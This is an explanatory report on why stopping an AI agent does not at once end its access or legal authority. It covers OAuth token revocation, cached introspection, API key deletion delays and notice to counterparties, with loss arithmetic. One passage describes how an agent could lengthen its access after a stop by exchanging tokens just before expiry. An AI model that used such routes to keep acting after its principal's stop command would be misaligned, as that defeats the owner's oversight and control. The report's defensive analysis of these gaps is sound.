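# The gap between revoking an AI agent's credentials and ending its legal authority

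## What has to end when an AI agent is switched off?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to choose actions and carry them out in other systems. It may send email, query a database, book travel or order goods. To do this for someone, an agent needs technical access, so that other computers accept its requests. For its orders to bind anybody, it also needs legal authority, which means that the law treats them as the orders of the person or company it works for. In practice, access and authority tend to end at different times and for different reasons, although someone who switches an agent off usually expects both to end at that moment.

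The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance describes agents as systems that run without continuous human intervention, some of which create sub-agents for parts of a task. An agent may therefore do something unwelcome while nobody is watching, and there may be several programs to stop by the time someone sends the stop command.

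### Principal, platform and counterparty

The principal is the person or company on whose behalf an AI agent acts. The term comes from the law of agency, which governs what happens when one party acts through another. In the textbook *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, Kleinberger (2011) gives the examples of a building owner whose manager accepts a tenant and a bank whose tellers take deposits. The owner and the bank are principals, and the manager and the tellers are their agents. Kleinberger adds that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, even when it serves as a go-between. "AI agent" is therefore an engineering term, and a lawyer who applies agency law to an AI agent is arguing by analogy.

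The platform is the company that hosts the agent, or issues or manages its credentials. One company often does all of this, but a business might rent its agent from one vendor and get the agent's logins from another. In that case, only the host can halt the program and only the issuer can cancel the logins.

The counterparty is the supplier, bank or other party that deals with the principal through the agent. It receives requests that carry a valid login, but it cannot see the control panel the principal uses to stop the agent.

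### Credentials

A credential is anything a service accepts as proof that a request may go ahead, such as a token, a key, a password or an open session. A token is a string of characters that a program sends with its requests. An access token is usually short-lived, and the agent presents it with every request to a service. A refresh token lasts longer and is used only to obtain new access tokens. Some access tokens are self-contained, meaning that a service can check them by their signature and expiry time without asking the issuer.

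Someone can hold a credential without being entitled to use it. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, points out that any person, system or service that obtains an ordinary bearer token can present it. A copy left in a log file works as well as the original. The Australian guidance describes a company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An intruder takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments under the agent's trusted identity. If that intruder had also copied the agent's key, an owner who halted only the agent's program would leave the key working.

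### Actual and apparent authority

US courts often start from the definitions in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of the common law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. An agent has actual authority when, at the time of acting, it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has shown it, that the principal wishes it to act that way. Suppose a shop owner tells an employee to order whatever stock the shop needs. He has actual authority to order stock. If she later tells him to stop, he can no longer reasonably believe that she wants him to order stock, so his actual authority ends.

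Apparent authority is an agent's power to bind the principal because a third party reasonably believes, based on something the principal said or did, that the agent is authorized. Suppose the same owner had introduced her buyer to a wholesaler and paid for his orders every month for a year. What she told the buyer on Friday doesn't change the wholesaler's belief, so an order he places on Monday may still bind her. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) distinguishes the two kinds of authority by whose belief matters, the agent's for actual authority and the third party's for apparent authority. According to the American Law Institute, ending actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority.

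The definition of actual authority is hard to apply to software because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes. Apparent authority is easier to apply because the relevant belief is the supplier's or the bank's.

### Four events behind one button

A stop button looks like a single switch. For an agent to lose both its access and its power to bind anyone, however, at least four things have to happen:

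1. The agent's process halts.
2. The issuer cancels the credential.
3. Services stop accepting the credential.
4. Counterparties learn that the agent no longer acts for the principal.

Halting the process reliably is difficult. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which covers the software that runs a model's tools, treats a stop as a race, because when the command arrives, a tool may be about to start, a failed request may be waiting to retry, and helper agents may be at work. Software that checks for a stop command once per step needs few checks but can let one more tool start after the command arrives. Checking before every tool start and every new request to the model prevents this but requires more checks. Even killing the program can leave a one-shot run's command running, if the kill comes in the brief interval before the run has set up its handling of stop signals.

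Work can also continue outside the agent's process. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has put a message in a remote queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The person in charge then cancels the task and receives a success response, revokes the token, and sees the local program exit. All three observations are accurate, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a completed transaction. Zhu and Wang also note that the cancel commands in two common agent protocols, MCP (which connects agents to tools) and A2A (which connects agents to each other), are requests for cooperation and don't guarantee that the underlying work has stopped. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as placing an order that a supplier accepted five minutes earlier.

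Cancelling the credential is the event the platform controls most fully, at least where the platform is the issuer. The issuer marks the token as revoked in its own records, which can be nearly instant but can also be incomplete. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from de-provisioning the agent, which means permanently removing its identity and all its entitlements. An agent that has only had its credentials revoked may keep its registration and its trusted connections to other systems. Some kinds of token also let an agent give a sub-agent a copy with narrower permissions without contacting the issuer, and South finds no clear, immediate way to carry a revocation down a chain of such copies.

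The services that receive the agent's requests accept or refuse them, so a change in the issuer's records matters only once it affects what those services do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* by Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) is the internet standard for revocation in OAuth, the usual framework for giving software limited access to an account. It provides that invalidation takes place immediately, but allows for a propagation delay during which some servers may not have been notified. Some services add a further delay by checking an agent's permissions only once, at start-up. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that an old "allow" decision can then let through actions that a fresh check would have refused.

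Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested how far services' behaviour can differ from the issuer's records. They set up eight gateways, the checkpoints through which an agent's tool calls pass, and two relay servers that each forwarded revocations to four of them. In the faulty runs, they blocked only the link between one relay and its gateways. That relay acknowledged and stored the revocation, so delivery appeared to the issuer to have succeeded. But its four gateways admitted all 112 calls they received, out of 225 in total. This happened in each of 30 rounds, and a second run on fresh servers gave identical counts. With the link open, the gateways admitted none of the calls.

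The share is roughly half because of how the researchers divided the calls, so it doesn't measure how often revocations fail in ordinary use. But the experiment shows that an old credential can still work elsewhere after the issuer has confirmed its revocation. Liu and colleagues got a similar result with a live agent that chose each step itself. Under the fault, the gateways allowed 344 calls after the revocation, and those calls made 145 changes to files and databases. Under normal delivery, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent attempted.

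Zhu and Wang reach the same conclusion in a different way. In their tests, neither cancelling the task nor retiring the authority at its source prevented an action that was already scheduled. Adding a block at the receiving service did prevent it. Their test suite is small and they built it to show the mechanism, but it suggests that a stop must take effect at the receiving service to prevent actions that are already scheduled.

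The supplier's staff do not learn from any of this that the agent has been dismissed. They might wonder about a refused request, but it could equally mean that a token had expired in the ordinary way. Generally, someone has to send the supplier a message, and someone there has to receive it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that conventional notice cannot keep up when an agent deals with many counterparties at machine speed, and that the principal remains exposed until notice arrives. They are promoting a legal registry for agents that would push revocations straight into counterparties' systems, so they have some interest in making the problem look large. Still, an owner whose agent buys from forty suppliers has forty notices to send, and they may all take effect at different times.

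### Revocation delay and notice delay

Blycha and colleagues propose recording the legal end of an agent's authority and the agent's technical stop as separate events, each with its own time. This report makes a similar distinction with two measures, both counted from the principal's stop command. The revocation delay is the time until no service accepts the old credential. The notice delay is the time until a given counterparty has legal notice of the command.

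The revocation delay is as long as the slowest service takes to cut off the agent's access. The notice delay can differ for each counterparty, and either delay can be longer. If an owner telephones her supplier straight away, the notice delay may be one minute, even if the agent's token works for another hour. If her platform cuts off all access within seconds but she tells nobody, the notice delay continues indefinitely. Her supplier may still believe that the agent speaks for her, and may act on a message the agent sent by a route that needs no token.

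### A bicycle maker's purchasing agent

Suppose a bicycle maker uses an AI agent to order custom parts from a supplier. The supplier sells on invoice, so no card or bank payment takes place when the agent orders. A single platform hosts the agent and issues its credentials. The agent's access token is self-contained, so the supplier's ordering service checks its signature and expiry time without contacting the platform. The owner then decides to switch the agent off.

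| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:40 | The platform issues an access token with a life of 60 minutes |
| 12:00 | The owner presses stop, and the platform cancels the refresh token at once |
| 12:10 | The agent orders parts for $8,000 |
| 12:25 | The supplier reads the owner's notice that the agent has no further authority |
| 12:30 | The agent orders parts for $5,000, and the order goes through |
| 12:40 | The access token expires |

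The agent can still order at 12:10 because the stop command failed to halt its process and it still holds a working access token. Cancelling the refresh token prevents the agent from getting a new access token, but the current one still works. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn of this problem where the issuer cannot revoke access tokens. At noon the token is 20 minutes into its 60-minute lifetime, so the revocation delay is 40 minutes. The notice delay for this supplier is 25 minutes, if reading the message counts as legal notice.

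The agent's token works for both the $8,000 order and the $5,000 order, and the two requests look the same to the ordering service. The supplier has heard nothing when the agent places the $8,000 order, but by the time of the $5,000 order it has had the owner's message for five minutes.

The owner wanted neither order, and custom parts are hard to sell to anyone else, so up to $13,000 is at stake. The bicycle maker can point out that it gave the stop command before either order. The supplier can reply that both orders arrived with a valid credential, but for the second it also has to explain why it did not act on the notice. The platform supplied both the stop button and the token that still worked after the stop command. The gap between access and authority leaves open which of the three should bear the loss, and whether the answer is the same for both orders.

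## Why does a revoked credential go on working?

The bicycle maker's agent could still order at 12:30 because the supplier's ordering service checked the agent's token, which hadn't changed since noon, without contacting the platform. Following a token through OAuth, from the owner's consent to the token's cancellation, helps explain why a supplier would accept orders on that basis.

### From consent to revocation

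Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, describes the practice that OAuth replaced. People gave an outside program their password, and the program stored it. They could shut out one program only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. OAuth gives each program its own credential, so an owner can cancel one and leave the rest alone. For the bicycle maker, the steps are roughly these:

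1. The owner logs in at the platform's issuing server and agrees that the agent may use the company's ordering account. The agent never sees her password.
2. The issuing server gives the agent a code that represents her consent.
3. The agent sends the code back, proves which program it is, and receives an access token and usually a refresh token.
4. The agent sends the access token to the supplier's ordering service with each order. The service checks the token and accepts the order if the token is valid.
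5. When the access token expires, the agent sends the refresh token to the issuer and gets a new access token.
6. When the owner presses stop, the platform cancels the refresh token and, if it can, the access token.

The refresh token goes only to the issuer, so cancelling it takes effect as soon as the issuer updates its records. The access token goes to the supplier's service, and Hardt leaves communication between that service and the issuer outside the standard. An issuer and a supplier can therefore both comply fully with OAuth even if the issuer has no way to tell the supplier about a cancellation.

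RFC 7009, the revocation standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, followed ten months later and covers step 6. It says that issuers must support revoking refresh tokens but only that they "should" support revoking access tokens. In internet standards, "should" allows exceptions, so an issuer that cannot revoke access tokens may still comply. The bicycle maker's platform is such an issuer. RFC 7009 tells operators of these systems to include the surviving access tokens in their risk analysis.

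When an issuer cancels a refresh token, it should also cancel all access tokens based on the same consent, if it is able to cancel access tokens. But if a program asks the issuer to cancel an access token, the issuer may leave the refresh token valid. A stop button that cancelled only the access token could therefore leave the agent able to use the refresh token to get a new access token a second later.

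The issuer's reply to a revocation request is also weak evidence that the token has stopped working. RFC 7009 prescribes the same success code whether the issuer has just revoked the token or the token was never valid. In *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works*, Lane (2026) concludes from Michał Piszczek's essay on revocation that a success code shows only that the server processed the request without an error. RFC 7009 also asks implementers to minimize the propagation delay after a real revocation but sets no time limit.

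### Tokens that a service can check alone

To make a self-contained token, the issuer writes down which program the token is for, what the program may do and when the permission ends, then signs this text with a secret key. Any service that has the matching public key can confirm that the issuer signed the text and that nobody has altered it. The most common format is the JSON Web Token. *Evaluating the Performance of a Novel JWT Revocation Strategy* (Jánoky, Ekler and Levendovszky, 2021) traces this format's main advantage and its greatest weakness to the same property, that the token is valid by itself. Because of this, a system can spread checking over as many servers as it likes, but it has no simple way to revoke a token once the issuer has handed it out.

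A valid signature proves that the issuer once made a statement but not, as Lane explains, that the issuer still wants services to act on it. The issuer cannot change the agent's copy of the token, so a service can refuse the token before it expires only if the service receives newer information by another route. Lodderstedt and colleagues noted that an issuer and a service could set up such a route, but in 2013 there was no standard for it.

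The other common design uses a token that is a string with no meaning outside the issuer's records. The service has to look it up with the issuer whenever an agent presents it, and the issuer can refuse it then. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardized this lookup. The service identifies itself, sends the token to the issuer, and gets back a response with one required field, "active", which is either true or false. Before answering "true", the issuer has to run every check that applies to the token, including whether it has expired or been revoked.

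Introspection also works for self-contained tokens if the issuer records which ones it has revoked. If the bicycle maker's platform had offered introspection and the supplier's service had used it for every order, the service would have refused both the $8,000 and $5,000 orders.

But it would not have learned why. Richer advises issuers to give no reason when a token is inactive, to avoid telling an outsider more than necessary. So introspection can bring the revocation delay close to zero without shortening the notice delay much.

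Checking tokens with the issuer can also bring back the delay it was meant to remove. Asking about every request takes time, so Richer lets a service cache the issuer's answer, or store it and reuse it. Suppose the supplier's service asks about the agent's token ten seconds before noon, gets the answer "true", and keeps it for 60 seconds. The owner presses stop at noon. For the next 50 seconds the service goes on accepting the agent's orders, although the issuer would now answer "false". Richer forbids keeping an answer past the token's stated expiry and suggests that highly sensitive services turn caching off. Within those limits, the designer chooses how long to keep answers. A service that kept them for an hour could accept a revoked token for almost that long, which would be little better than never asking.

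Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, treats all of this as one problem. He describes every token as a cached copy of a permission that existed when the issuer created it, so revoking the token means getting a change to everyone who holds an old copy. Processor designers have long faced a similar problem with copies of data in memory. On this view, the two token designs differ less than they first seem to, because both rely on a copy that can be out of date. That copy can be as old as the token itself in a self-contained design, or as old as the cached answer with introspection.

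The same reasoning applies to systems that fetch updates on a schedule. In a German blueprint for access control that Lane examines, the servers that decide on requests poll for changes to the rules. An old permission can stay in effect for as long as the interval between two polls, so Lane wants the designers to record that interval as a security setting, although it looks like a performance setting.

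### Keys, sessions and exchanged tokens

Many agents also hold an API key, a fixed string that identifies an account to a service and often has no expiry date. To revoke it, somebody has to remember that the key exists and delete it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) compares six kinds of credential and describes the revocation of API keys as manual and irregular.

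A deletion takes time to reach every server. A large service usually keeps copies of its key list on many servers, often on several continents, so that a nearby machine can answer each request quickly. Engineers call this arrangement eventual consistency because all the copies will agree in the end if nobody makes further changes, but until then some may be out of date. An agent whose requests go to different servers may get a refusal from one and an acceptance from the next, so an owner who tries the deleted key once and sees a refusal has tested only one server. A server that never receives the deletion will go on accepting a key that has no expiry date, whereas an access token that escapes revocation will still expire.

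Other agents use websites through a browser, much as a person would. When someone logs in, the site checks the password and gives the browser a session cookie, a small file that the browser sends back with every later request. The site then checks the cookie instead of the password, so changing the password affects the next login, but open sessions continue unless the site also ends them.

Tokens can likewise keep working after a password changes. Wong (2025), a product manager at Microsoft, announced a faster way to cut off access to Azure DevOps, the company's service for software teams. Access could traditionally continue for up to an hour after a user changed a password or an administrator disabled the account. The names of commands can also mislead. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) points out that the command for revoking a user's sessions in Microsoft's identity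 service affects only refresh tokens, so an access token that someone already holds can work for up to 90 minutes more.

Connections that stay open are even harder to handle. Lane mentions the WebSocket, a connection over which two programs can exchange messages for hours. If a service checks the credential only when the connection opens, the agent can keep sending commands after the credential has expired.

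Access can also continue through tokens issued in exchange for the revoked one. A service that receives an agent's token sometimes needs to call another service, so it trades the token for a new one that the second service will accept. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines this trade as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the two tokens. It says that passing a revocation on to the new token may be desirable, but leaves that to each implementation. It also allows the issuer to add a refresh token when a program needs access after the original credential is no longer valid, for example when the user has gone offline. The refresh token is convenient for overnight work, but it can remain valid after the owner orders the program to stop.

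Chiradeep (2026) raised two points on the mailing list of the group that maintains OAuth. If a user withdraws consent from one agent, tokens that other agents obtained through it remain valid until they expire. The normal refresh procedure also doesn't require the original token again, so an agent could keep renewing its access after consent is withdrawn. Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services replied that issuers already have several ways to run extra checks, and that the token exchange standard treats refresh tokens as the exception. His reply shows that a careful issuer can avoid the problem, but not that every issuer that complies with the standard will, and an owner usually can't tell whether hers does.

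Some products extend revocation to derived tokens. According to Thales' *OAuth Token Exchange*, revoking a token on the company's identity platform invalidates every token obtained from it, while revoking one of the later tokens does not affect the original. Thales can do this because the same platform issues both the original and the exchanged tokens. If the tokens had different issuers, one would have to inform the other, and Surapani and colleagues list how quickly partner organizations learn of a revocation among the unresolved questions. Zhu and Wang treat a successful revocation as evidence only about the named token, not about credentials derived from it, cached permissions, or work that a service has already accepted.

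### The arithmetic of the delay

If an agent's access tokens have a fixed lifetime, the agent gets a new one whenever the old one expires, and the owner's stop command arrives at a random moment, then the current token has half its lifetime left on average and its full lifetime at most. A 60-minute token would have an average of 30 minutes left and a maximum of 60, while a 5-minute token would have an average of 2.5 minutes left and a maximum of 5.

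Programs often renew a token a little early to avoid using an expired one, which raises the average time left on the token when the agent is stopped. If the agent renews its 60-minute token when five minutes remain, and is stopped at a random moment, the token has between 5 and 60 minutes left, or 32.5 on average.

When a service checks credentials by introspection and caches the answers, a revoked credential can keep working for up to the cache time C, because the service may have stored its answer just before the revocation. The average is C/2 if the agent sends requests so often that the service renews each answer as soon as it expires. Any time the issuer takes to update its own records adds to these delays. Parakhin's formula for this design likewise adds the network delay to the interval between checks.

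When an agent holds several credentials, as most do, its revocation delay is the longest of the individual delays. If the bicycle maker's agent also had a browser session with eight hours left and nobody ended it, the revocation delay would be eight hours, however short its tokens were. Holding more credentials of the same kind also lengthens the average delay. With two 60-minute tokens issued at unrelated times, the one that lasts longer has 40 minutes left on average; with five, the average is 50 minutes. For n such tokens with lifetime L, it is nL/(n + 1).

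An agent can lengthen the delay by exchanging its token for a new one just before the old one expires. The delay then becomes the life the old token had left at the stop plus the new token's whole life. The bicycle maker's agent had a token that was good until 12:40. If it had exchanged that token at 12:39 for one with a 60-minute life, it could have kept ordering until 13:39, 99 minutes after the stop. This works only if the issuer handling the exchange still accepts the old token, and an issuer that had recorded the owner's stop ought to refuse. If the issuer does accept it, and the agent can keep exchanging each new token, the delay has no upper limit.

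To turn a delay into money, multiply it by two other quantities:

**Expected loss = transaction rate × mean loss per transaction × delay**

The transaction rate is how often the agent transacts after the stop command. The mean loss is usually less than the price. If the supplier took back standard parts for a 10 percent fee, an unwanted $6,500 order would cost the bicycle maker $650. For custom parts that nobody else wants, the loss is close to the full price.

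If the bicycle maker's agent places three orders an hour and each loses an average of $6,500, every minute of delay costs an average of $325.

| Arrangement | Mean delay | Worst delay | Expected loss at mean delay | Expected loss at worst delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | $9,750 | $19,500 |
| 5-minute token | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | $813 | $1,625 |
| Introspection with a 60-second cache | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | $163 | $325 |

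The delay on the day was 40 minutes, for which the formula gives two orders and a loss of $13,000. This matches what happened because the assumed rate and mean loss come from those same two orders. Dividing the loss at 12:25, when the supplier read the owner's notice, gives $8,125 for the 25 minutes before notice and $4,875 for the 15 minutes after, close to the actual orders of $8,000 and $5,000. Shortening the revocation delay to 25 minutes would remove only the loss after notice, which matters if the law treats losses before and after notice differently.

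The averages in the table can be misleading for a single stop. With a 5-minute token, no order would get through in about seven stops out of eight, while in the eighth, orders getting through would cost around $6,500. On the day in question, the last 5-minute token would have expired by 12:05, before either order.

The rate of requests matters as much as the delay in revocation. In Parakhin's example, a 60-second delay lets through 60 requests from a person who makes about one a second and 6,000 from an agent that makes 100 a second. He also simulated an agent making 100 requests per time step. It got 6,000 requests through when its credential was left to expire after 60 steps, 2,400 when the system checked the credential every 23 steps, and 500 when the issuer sent out the cancellation at once over a network with a five-step delay. Because the simulated agent worked at a constant speed,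 these results reproduce the formula of rate times delay and cannot show how real agents behave after a stop.

Piszczek's essay, as Lane reports it, estimates the loss from the delay with nearly the same formula. At 100 actions a second, a 15-minute token allows 90,000 actions, and Piszczek doubts that anyone should call such a token short-lived. When nobody can honestly estimate the mean loss, he suggests reporting only the number of actions. That number can mislead, because very few businesses place 90,000 orders in 15 minutes, and an agent making 100 requests a second is probably reading data for most of them.

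The formula also assumes that the agent keeps behaving as before, although owners often stop an agent because something has gone wrong. An agent stuck in a loop may place orders much faster than usual. Parakhin adds that a hostile party controlling an agent could choose the most damaging operations available. The mean loss from ordinary trading would be far too low an estimate for an intruder with a stolen key.

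### Why designers accept the delay

A designer could avoid most of this by making every service check every request with the issuer, but one drawback is that this takes time. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) write that a token is extremely hard or even impossible to revoke if a service can check it entirely offline, while any online check delays the transaction. If one agent has delegated to another and the service checks every link in the chain, the delay grows with the chain. They still think the delay is acceptable in most cases because networks are so widely available. They are surely right about the bicycle maker, since nobody would notice an extra fraction of a second on an $8,000 order for custom parts. But for an agent that reads thousands of small records, the checks could take longer than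 the reading.

Frequent checks also increase the load on the issuer. An agent that makes 100 requests a second causes 6,000 queries a minute if the service checks each request, but only one if the service caches the answer for 60 seconds. Shorter token lifetimes add load too. An agent that runs all day renews a 60-minute token 24 times and a 5-minute token 288 times. For a platform with 10,000 such agents, that means 240,000 renewals a day with the longer lifetime and 2.88 million with the shorter one. The platform pays for the extra renewals, while the losses in the table fall on the bicycle maker or its supplier unless a contract or a court shifts them. A platform that considers only its own costs will therefore tend to choose longer lifetimes than its customers would.

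Even organizations that bear the risk themselves settle on token lifetimes of about an hour. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* bars the ministry's developers from changing the one-hour default. If the ministry allowed eight hours and someone stole a token, it could not end the session until the eight hours were over. Microsoft, whose access tokens also last an hour by default, experimented with shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less pleasant and less reliable without eliminating the risks. This is Microsoft's account of its own product, but it is at least evidence that short lifetimes have real drawbacks.

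The reliability problem is easiest to see when the issuer breaks down. Services that check self-contained tokens can carry on without it until the tokens expire. If agents renew 60-minute tokens only at expiry and at evenly spread times, a 20-minute outage would cut off a third of them at some point. With 5-minute tokens, all of them would lose access within the first five minutes. A service that introspects every request and caches nothing must immediately either refuse every request or accept tokens it cannot check. The remaining token life that lets an agent keep working after a stop command also keeps it running through an outage. Chiradeep adds that if every handover in a chain of agents needs the issuer's approval, an outage halts all cooperation between them.

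An issuer could also wait to report a revocation as complete until every holder of the token has acknowledged it, but Parakhin notes that one offline agent could then hold up the whole process.

Microsoft gives resilience as a reason for making some tokens last longer. It issues these tokens for services that can receive prompt notices of important changes, such as a disabled account. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) puts their maximum life at 28 hours, against the usual 60 to 90 minutes. Microsoft reasons that these services can end access in response to such changes, so they need not rely on tokens expiring quickly. When the notices arrive, access ends after a short delay, and the longer token life gives good protection against outages. But if a notice never arrived, as with Liu and colleagues' blocked relay, a service that relied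 on notices alone could go on accepting the old token for up to 28 hours.

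## How long does the delay last in practice?

If an API key never expires, the delay depends entirely on how fast its deletion reaches the provider's servers. An outsider can measure this only by deleting keys and timing how long they keep working. Leon (2026) did this in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, testing Google's standard API keys, which give programs access to services such as Maps, the BigQuery database and the Gemini AI models.

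### Ten deleted Google keys

Leon, a researcher at the security company Aikido, ran ten trials over two days. In each trial he created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. He measured the delay from the deletion to the last request Google accepted. The shortest delay was nearly 8 minutes, the median about 16 and the longest nearly 23. He made spot checks a few weeks later to rule out a temporary network fault.

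The longest possible delay may be greater than any Leon measured. Google decides which server handles each request, so he could only try to reach many servers by sending many requests, and he limited the number to avoid burdening the system. He points out that an attacker would have no reason to limit their requests, and he can't say whether sending more would have found a server that accepted the key for longer. Ten trials are also too few to reveal rare cases. If an eleventh trial followed the same pattern, it would have a one in eleven chance of producing the longest delay yet. Leon sensibly advises people to allow 30 minutes for a leaked key to stop working after they delete it, but he chose that margin himself and Google doesn't guarantee it.

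Access declined unevenly during the delay. One minute after deletion, 79 percent of requests succeeded in one trial and 5 percent in another. Even the lower rate gives little protection against a program that retries. If each request has an independent 5 percent chance of success, a program has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through in 60 requests, which take 15 seconds at four requests a second.

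The same arithmetic makes it hard for an owner to test whether the key has stopped working. At a 5 percent success rate, her first ten requests would all fail about 60 percent of the time, and more often if the provider keeps sending them to the same server.

Success rates also varied by location. In five more trials, Leon sent requests in parallel from rented machines in three Google regions. In the first minute of one trial, Google accepted 82 percent of requests from the eastern United States, 60 percent from western Europe and 32 percent from Southeast Asia. Over the whole delay, the median success rate was about 49 percent for the American and European machines and 22 percent for the Asian one. Leon had expected the more distant machines to lose access later. He can't explain the pattern from outside Google, since a machine in Singapore doesn't necessarily connect to servers in Singapore.

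An owner can follow some of this in Google's console, the website where customers manage their services. It shows successful requests by key, so she can see whether anybody is still using the deleted one. Refused requests are harder to interpret because the console groups those from all deleted keys as "unknown". A burst of refusals might come from the agent she has just stopped, or from a forgotten program whose key she deleted last month. She can't speed up the deletion or confirm that it has reached every server.

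The delay also weakens the common precaution of creating a key for a single job and deleting it afterwards. A standard Google key created for a five-minute job could work for 28 minutes in total.

### Faster keys, and why four seconds can be too long

Leon saw the same behaviour with keys for Maps and BigQuery as with keys for Gemini, so he attributes the delay to the type of key. Two other Google credentials stopped working much sooner after deletion. A service-account key, which identifies a program instead of a person, took about 5 seconds, and a newer format of Gemini key took about a minute.

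Leon argues from this that Google could fix the standard keys as well. Bitdefender, another security company, says Google had closed his report on the grounds that a fix was infeasible. The faster keys show that quick deletion is possible at Google's scale, but they may run on different infrastructure, and moving the standard keys to it could be expensive.

Leon also cites an earlier finding by Eduard Agavriloae that a deleted access key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, kept working for about 4 seconds, during which its holder could use it to create new credentials. Multiplying rate, loss and delay would badly underestimate this risk, because a request for a new credential has to succeed only once and the new credential keeps working after the old key stops. The owner has to find and cancel it separately, so the intruder may keep access for much longer than 4 seconds.

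| Credential | Measured by | Time it worked after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Google standard API key | Leon, ten trials | Nearly 8 minutes at the shortest, about 16 at the median, nearly 23 at the longest |
| Google Gemini key, newer format | Leon | About 1 minute |
| Google service-account key | Leon | About 5 seconds |
| AWS access key | Agavriloae, as cited by Leon | About 4 seconds |

If the bicycle maker's supplier used API keys like these, a 16-minute delay would cost an average of $5,200 at the earlier rate of $325 a minute, and a 23-minute delay about $7,500, compared with $27 for a key that stopped working in 5 seconds. These sums assume that the supplier's servers accept every order. If they accepted 49 percent and the agent never retried, the 16-minute figure would fall to about $2,550. An agent that does retry would soon get most of its orders through, so the higher figure is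 safer to plan with.

Leon warns that someone with a deleted key to a project that uses Gemini could still download uploaded files and stored conversations, which a refund would not undo. The holder could also run up charges. According to Bitdefender, the spending caps on Google's higher Gemini tiers range from $20,000 to $100,000 or more.

### Google's response

Google first closed Leon's report as "won't fix". As he understood it, the team regarded the delay as a known property of the system, not a security problem. Leon's article came out on 21 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for 23 minutes research shows* (2026). On 22 May Google reopened the report and gave it the highest priority. Some press accounts, such as Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*, mention only the refusal.

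Google doesn't appear to have announced a fix for the deletion delay since then, but it has been replacing the keys that Gemini customers use. According to Google's documentation, its developer site, AI Studio, now creates only "authorization keys", each of which belongs to a service account. Google set September 2026 as the date from which Gemini would refuse standard keys. In *AQ. prefix API key returns 401*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer whose software rejected the new keys asked for the old format back and was told that AI Studio would no longer issue it. The new keys have the same prefix as those that Leon timed at about a minute, so the delay for Gemini customers who have switched has probably fallen from as long as 23 minutes to about one.

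That improvement seems to be a side effect. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* traces the change to a different flaw, which the company disclosed in February. Keys that customers had made public for services like Maps could silently gain access to Gemini. The replacement applies only to Gemini, so it doesn't help with standard keys to Maps or BigQuery, where Leon saw the same long delay.

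Google also promises to quickly block authorization keys that its systems detect as leaked. This would help against a thief, but not against an agent that misuses its own key, because that key has not leaked. In its checklist for leaked keys, Google advises customers to create a replacement, install it and check that it works before they delete the old key, so that their software never loses service. Following these steps could lengthen the delay for an owner who is trying to stop an agent and who should delete the key first.

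### Delays that providers document

Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, offers a "kill switch" in its product for AI agents. Okta's support page describes it as a manual procedure in which an administrator disables the agent's record, then the application linked to it, and then the authorization server that issues the agent's tokens. Once all three are disabled, the agent can't obtain new tokens, but the tokens it already holds remain valid until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them separately.

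The time needed to complete the steps adds to the delay. Suppose an administrator needs ten minutes for all three and the agent's tokens last 60 minutes. If the agent renews its token just before the last step, it can keep working until almost 70 minutes after the administrator began. Revoking the existing tokens is in effect a fourth step, and it doesn't work at services that check self-contained tokens without contacting the issuer. If the agent has started sub-agents with their own records, the owner would presumably have to repeat the procedure for each one.

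According to Okta, policy violations and odd behaviour don't set off the switch, because automatic triggers are planned but not yet available. Customers who want a fast response have to set up their own monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure for staff to follow. The revocation delay starts with the stop command, so it doesn't include the time it takes someone to notice a problem, which can be much longer. If an agent goes wrong at three in the morning and the administrator reads the alert at eight, the agent may do more damage in those five hours than in the last hour before its token expires.

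The next table compares Okta's description with Google's deletion message and the Microsoft figures from the previous section. Its times come from statements about how the products work, not from trials.

| Product and action | Stated effect | Where stated |
|---|---|---|
| Google: deleting a standard API key | The key can no longer make requests | Google's deletion message, quoted by Leon |
| Okta: disabling an agent in all three places | No new tokens; existing ones work until they expire unless someone revokes them | Okta |
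| Microsoft Azure DevOps: disabling an account, before the faster method | Access could continue for up to an hour | Wong |
| Microsoft's identity service: ordinary access token | Lasts 60 to 90 minutes | Office 365 for IT Pros |
| Microsoft's identity service: token for a service that receives prompt notices | Access ends soon after a notice arrives; without one, the token can last 28 hours | Office 365 for IT Pros |

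A token's lifetime is a more dependable figure than a promise about deletion, because the token expires even if the revocation never arrives. Google's message implies that deletion takes effect immediately, but Leon measured delays of up to 23 minutes. A business that relies on deleting keys would benefit from repeating his test on its own providers, which takes little more than a spare key and a short program.

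### Work that outlives the agent

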